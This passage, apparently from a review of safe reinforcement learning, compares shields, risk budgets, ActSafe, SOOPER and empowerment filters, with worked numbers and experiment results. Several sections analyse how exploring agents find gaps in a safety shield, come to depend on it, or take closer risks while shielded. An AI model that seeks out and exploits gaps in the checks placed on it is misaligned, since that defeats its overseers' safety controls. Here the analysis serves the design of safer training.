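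*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the lookahead without a complete model. The method learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In navigation tasks, it made training considerably safer than checking single steps did, with equal task performance.

A shield that accepts a 5% risk at each decision can also let the total risk grow. Brorholt and colleagues' shield ignores the risks that the agent has already taken. An agent that took a 5% risk 20 times in a row would have about a 64% chance of at least one violation. A lasting exploration bonus could give it a reason to keep taking such risks.

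Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this with a violation budget. If the agent starts with a budget of 5% and takes an action with a 3% risk, it has about 2% left for all later actions. They also compare two ways of estimating risks from data. If an agent has tried an action 20 times without an accident, the best single estimate of the risk is zero, but the top of a 95% confidence interval is about 17%. After 1,000 safe attempts, the top of the interval falls to about 0.4%. With a risk limit of 1%, a shield that uses the single estimate permits the action in both cases, while one that uses the top of the interval blocks it after 20 attempts and permits it after 1,000.

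The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When samples were few, shields built on single estimates often missed the required safety level, although their agents earned high rewards. Shields built on intervals met the requirement, but reduced the reward until they had enough data. With very few samples, the method sometimes could not construct an interval-based shield.

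### How a bonus finds a shield's mistakes

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action equally often. An agent with an exploration bonus instead seeks out states with little data, so it tests a shield more often in the states where most of the shield's errors occur.

Suppose a shield lets an unsafe action through on 0.1% of steps in familiar states and 5% of steps in unfamiliar ones. With an ordinary agent that spends 1% of its time in unfamiliar states, the shield fails on about 0.15% of steps overall. With a curious agent that spends 30% of its time there, the same shield fails on about 1.6% of steps, roughly ten times as often. Testing the shield on the ordinary agent would therefore greatly understate the danger of using it with the curious one.

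A wider search also makes the agent more likely to find at least one gap in the shield. If each unfamiliar hazard has a 5% chance of getting past the shield, an agent that can reach ten hazards has about a 40% chance of finding a gap. With 100 hazards, the chance is 99.4%. This assumes that the errors are independent, but it shows why a shield that suits a weak agent may not suit one that can reach more places. Keeping a harm penalty as well as the shield would help, because an agent with no penalty has no reason to avoid a gap it has found.

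No published experiment appears to have compared a shield's miss rate with and without a novelty bonus, but the indirect evidence fits the argument. *ProSh* (2025) presents a shield whose guarantee depends on how accurately it has learned to estimate risk, and proposes a changing safety margin for early training. Novelty bonuses are usually largest then too. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that keeps training on old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations so that it doesn't forget them as the agent's behaviour changes.

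A shield can also encourage an agent to take risks. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports on agents that played two-player *Snake* under a reward scheme that encouraged them to cut off their opponent. Agents trained with a shield learned to win this way, which meant getting close to the other snake, instead of collecting apples at a distance. Getting close is harmless while the shield works, but it leaves less room for error when the shield fails.

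Making the shield more cautious can keep the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the shield. Brorholt and colleagues found that this could stop the agent from exploring large areas. In an environment with a stationary predator, one version of the shield kept the agent near its starting point, and others confined it to narrow paths.

Their solution is to let the agent take a random action without checking it on 5% of steps, or about five steps in a 100-step episode. Replacing the random choice with a novelty bonus would presumably make these steps more dangerous, because the agent would choose the actions it knew least about.

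Caution did not always make the final policy safer. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the agent first found an imperfect route, and a cautious shield then kept it on that route because the others looked riskier when there was little data about them. A more optimistic shield let the agent try the other routes.

### What happens without the shield

An agent that trains with a shield may never learn why the blocked actions are dangerous. When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the learning algorithm can credit the reward to the unsafe action, which gives the agent no reason to stop proposing it. The algorithm can instead penalize the proposal, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this does not guarantee a safe final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

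The *Snake* experiments measured how much agents depended on the shield. After training, each agent with the cutting-off reward played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one. Some of the agents had lost 100 points in training for every action that the shield blocked:

| Training | Reward without shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 | 870 | 913 |
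| Strict shield | 39.1 | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 60.3 | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield and penalties | 45.1 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent that had never had a shield did best and had the fewest collisions. Penalties for blocked actions closed only part of the gap. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the penalties were harder to learn from than real collisions, because they came several moves before the collision they were meant to prevent.

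An exploration bonus would probably increase this dependence. If the algorithm counts only the actions the agent carries out, a blocked action keeps a count of zero. An action taken 10,000 times earns a bonus of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, while the blocked action would earn the full bonus of 1 on its first use. If the shield failed while the bonus was active, the forbidden actions would be among the most attractive to the agent. Designers could reduce this effect by also counting actions the agent proposes, or by excluding blocked actions from the bonus.

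Some researchers try to reduce agents' reliance on the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences of unsafe actions. This deliberately allows some harm, so it suits cases where the shield is stricter than necessary. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between improving a policy at its task and training it towards safe corrections of its own actions. This method learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, so it does not have to handle exploration.

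Other researchers accept that the agent depends on the shield and keep it on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter doesn't have to lower the agent's eventual performance if it permits enough safe behaviour. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, which teaches a robot to choose strategies that the filter seldom has to correct. The agent's safety then depends entirely on the filter, including in situations that never came up in training.

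### Using uncertainty as both bonus and caution

A safe-set method restricts exploration to a set of policies certified as safe given what the agent currently knows, and enlarges the set as the agent learns. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure of uncertainty to guide exploration and to determine how cautious the agent should be.

The agent learns a model that predicts the next state and gives, for each prediction, an uncertainty σ that more data would reduce. The algorithm then works in two stages:

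1. For a set number of episodes, the agent ignores the task and earns σ as its reward. It may use only policies whose expected cost stays within the limit d under every model that still fits the data.
2. The agent then maximises the task reward under the same restriction.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the model predicts a cost of 15 for a policy, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 12. The worst-case cost is 27, so the policy stays outside the safe set. Exploring with similar policies already known to be safe might reduce the uncertainty to 6. The worst-case cost would then be 21, and the agent could add the policy to the safe set.

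The practical version estimates the worst case by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the cost, c + k·σ. In a linear sum, the bonus and this extra cost would combine into

β·σ − λ·k·σ = (β − λk)·σ

and the agent would either seek out uncertainty everywhere or avoid it everywhere. ActSafe avoids this by placing the cost in a constraint. The agent looks for the most uncertain experience available within the limit.

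As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the cost limit in every episode and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. Their assumptions are demanding:

- The agent starts with at least one safe policy, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.
- The cost function is known, and small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in cost and in what happens next.
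- The model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, so that the truth lies within the stated range.

The proof does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy overall. The safe set grows only towards policies that resemble those already in it, so the agent may never reach a better policy beyond a dangerous region. Because it stops searching there, the agent also avoids the requirement to keep trying everything, which leads to destruction or incapacitation in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

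### ActSafe compared with unrestricted exploration

As and colleagues compared ActSafe with OPAX, an algorithm that also explores where its model is uncertain but has no safety constraint. Each agent explored for ten episodes in two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe stayed within the safety limits, while OPAX broke them. A version of ActSafe that used its model's average prediction instead of the worst case also broke them, which suggests that planning for the worst case prevented the violations. ActSafe's caution also left it with a lower final reward than the other two.

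In these small tasks, the program approximated the constraint by subtracting a large multiple of any predicted excess cost. A large enough bonus could in principle have outweighed this penalty. For harder tasks with camera images, the researchers used a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted cost approaches the limit. They acknowledge that these tasks do not meet all the conditions for the barrier's guarantee.

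The image-based agents also started without a reliable model or a certified safe policy, so As and colleagues gave every agent 200,000 warm-up steps, out of 5 million, in which safety did not count. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the limits far less often than earlier methods in Safety Gym, though it scored slightly lower than the best of them. In versions with sparse rewards, it did much better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the limit once.

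Two further comparisons with OPAX show that safety does not always reduce reward much. In one, a simulated humanoid robot walked through a field of poles, and each pole it hit or fall it took counted as one accident. ActSafe caused far fewer accidents and performed competitively. In the other, a cart had to swing up a pole and received a reward only near the goal. ActSafe learned the task after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. The safety limit kept ActSafe in a smaller area that happened to contain the reward. If the reward had been outside that area, the limit would have hindered learning.

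### Exploring from a cautious fallback policy

ActSafe spends its first stage on exploration that may have nothing to do with the task. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues that hands control to a cautious fallback policy whenever the predicted cost gets too high, combines exploration and task learning in one objective. At each step of its simulated planning, the agent earns

task reward + weight × σ

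where the weight covers both the search for better rewards and the enlargement of the safe set. If a planned action would trigger the fallback, the simulated episode ends. The agent then receives a low estimate of the task reward that the fallback would earn from there. It therefore has a reason to find safe routes that do better than the fallback, and it presumably gives up any later bonuses by triggering it.

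Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks where the fallback policy had been trained under slightly different physics. They averaged the cost over batches of 128 runs and recorded the highest average reached during learning, so a few bad runs could go unnoticed. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within it.

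SOOPER then learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the fallback's reward. This is unusually direct evidence that an agent with an exploration bonus can learn safely outside a simulator. But the obstacles were known, and the guarantee assumes that the fallback is safe under every model the designers consider plausible. If the fallback fails in a new kind of situation, switching to it does not help.

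### Empowerment as a safety filter

Shields and safe sets both need someone to specify what counts as harm. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes using empowerment instead, so that a robot avoids states from which it probably cannot recover. Rifel plans to test this on an inverted pendulum, then on a robot that picks up and places objects around no-go zones, counting collisions and recoveries. The proposal gives only expected results.

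Rifel calls the measure a runtime filter, but the planned experiments weigh a penalty for low empowerment against the task reward, so a large enough bonus could outweigh the penalty. The tunnel test by Zhao and colleagues also added empowerment to the reward and did not block any actions.

A true filter would block any action that led to a state below some minimum level of empowerment. In the earlier grid example, a minimum of 1.2 bits would keep the robot out of the pit (0 bits) and allow it into corners (1.58 bits). It would also keep the robot out of the end of a corridor (1 bit), even though that state is harmless. It would not stop the robot from crushing a vase on open floor, where its empowerment is 2 bits.
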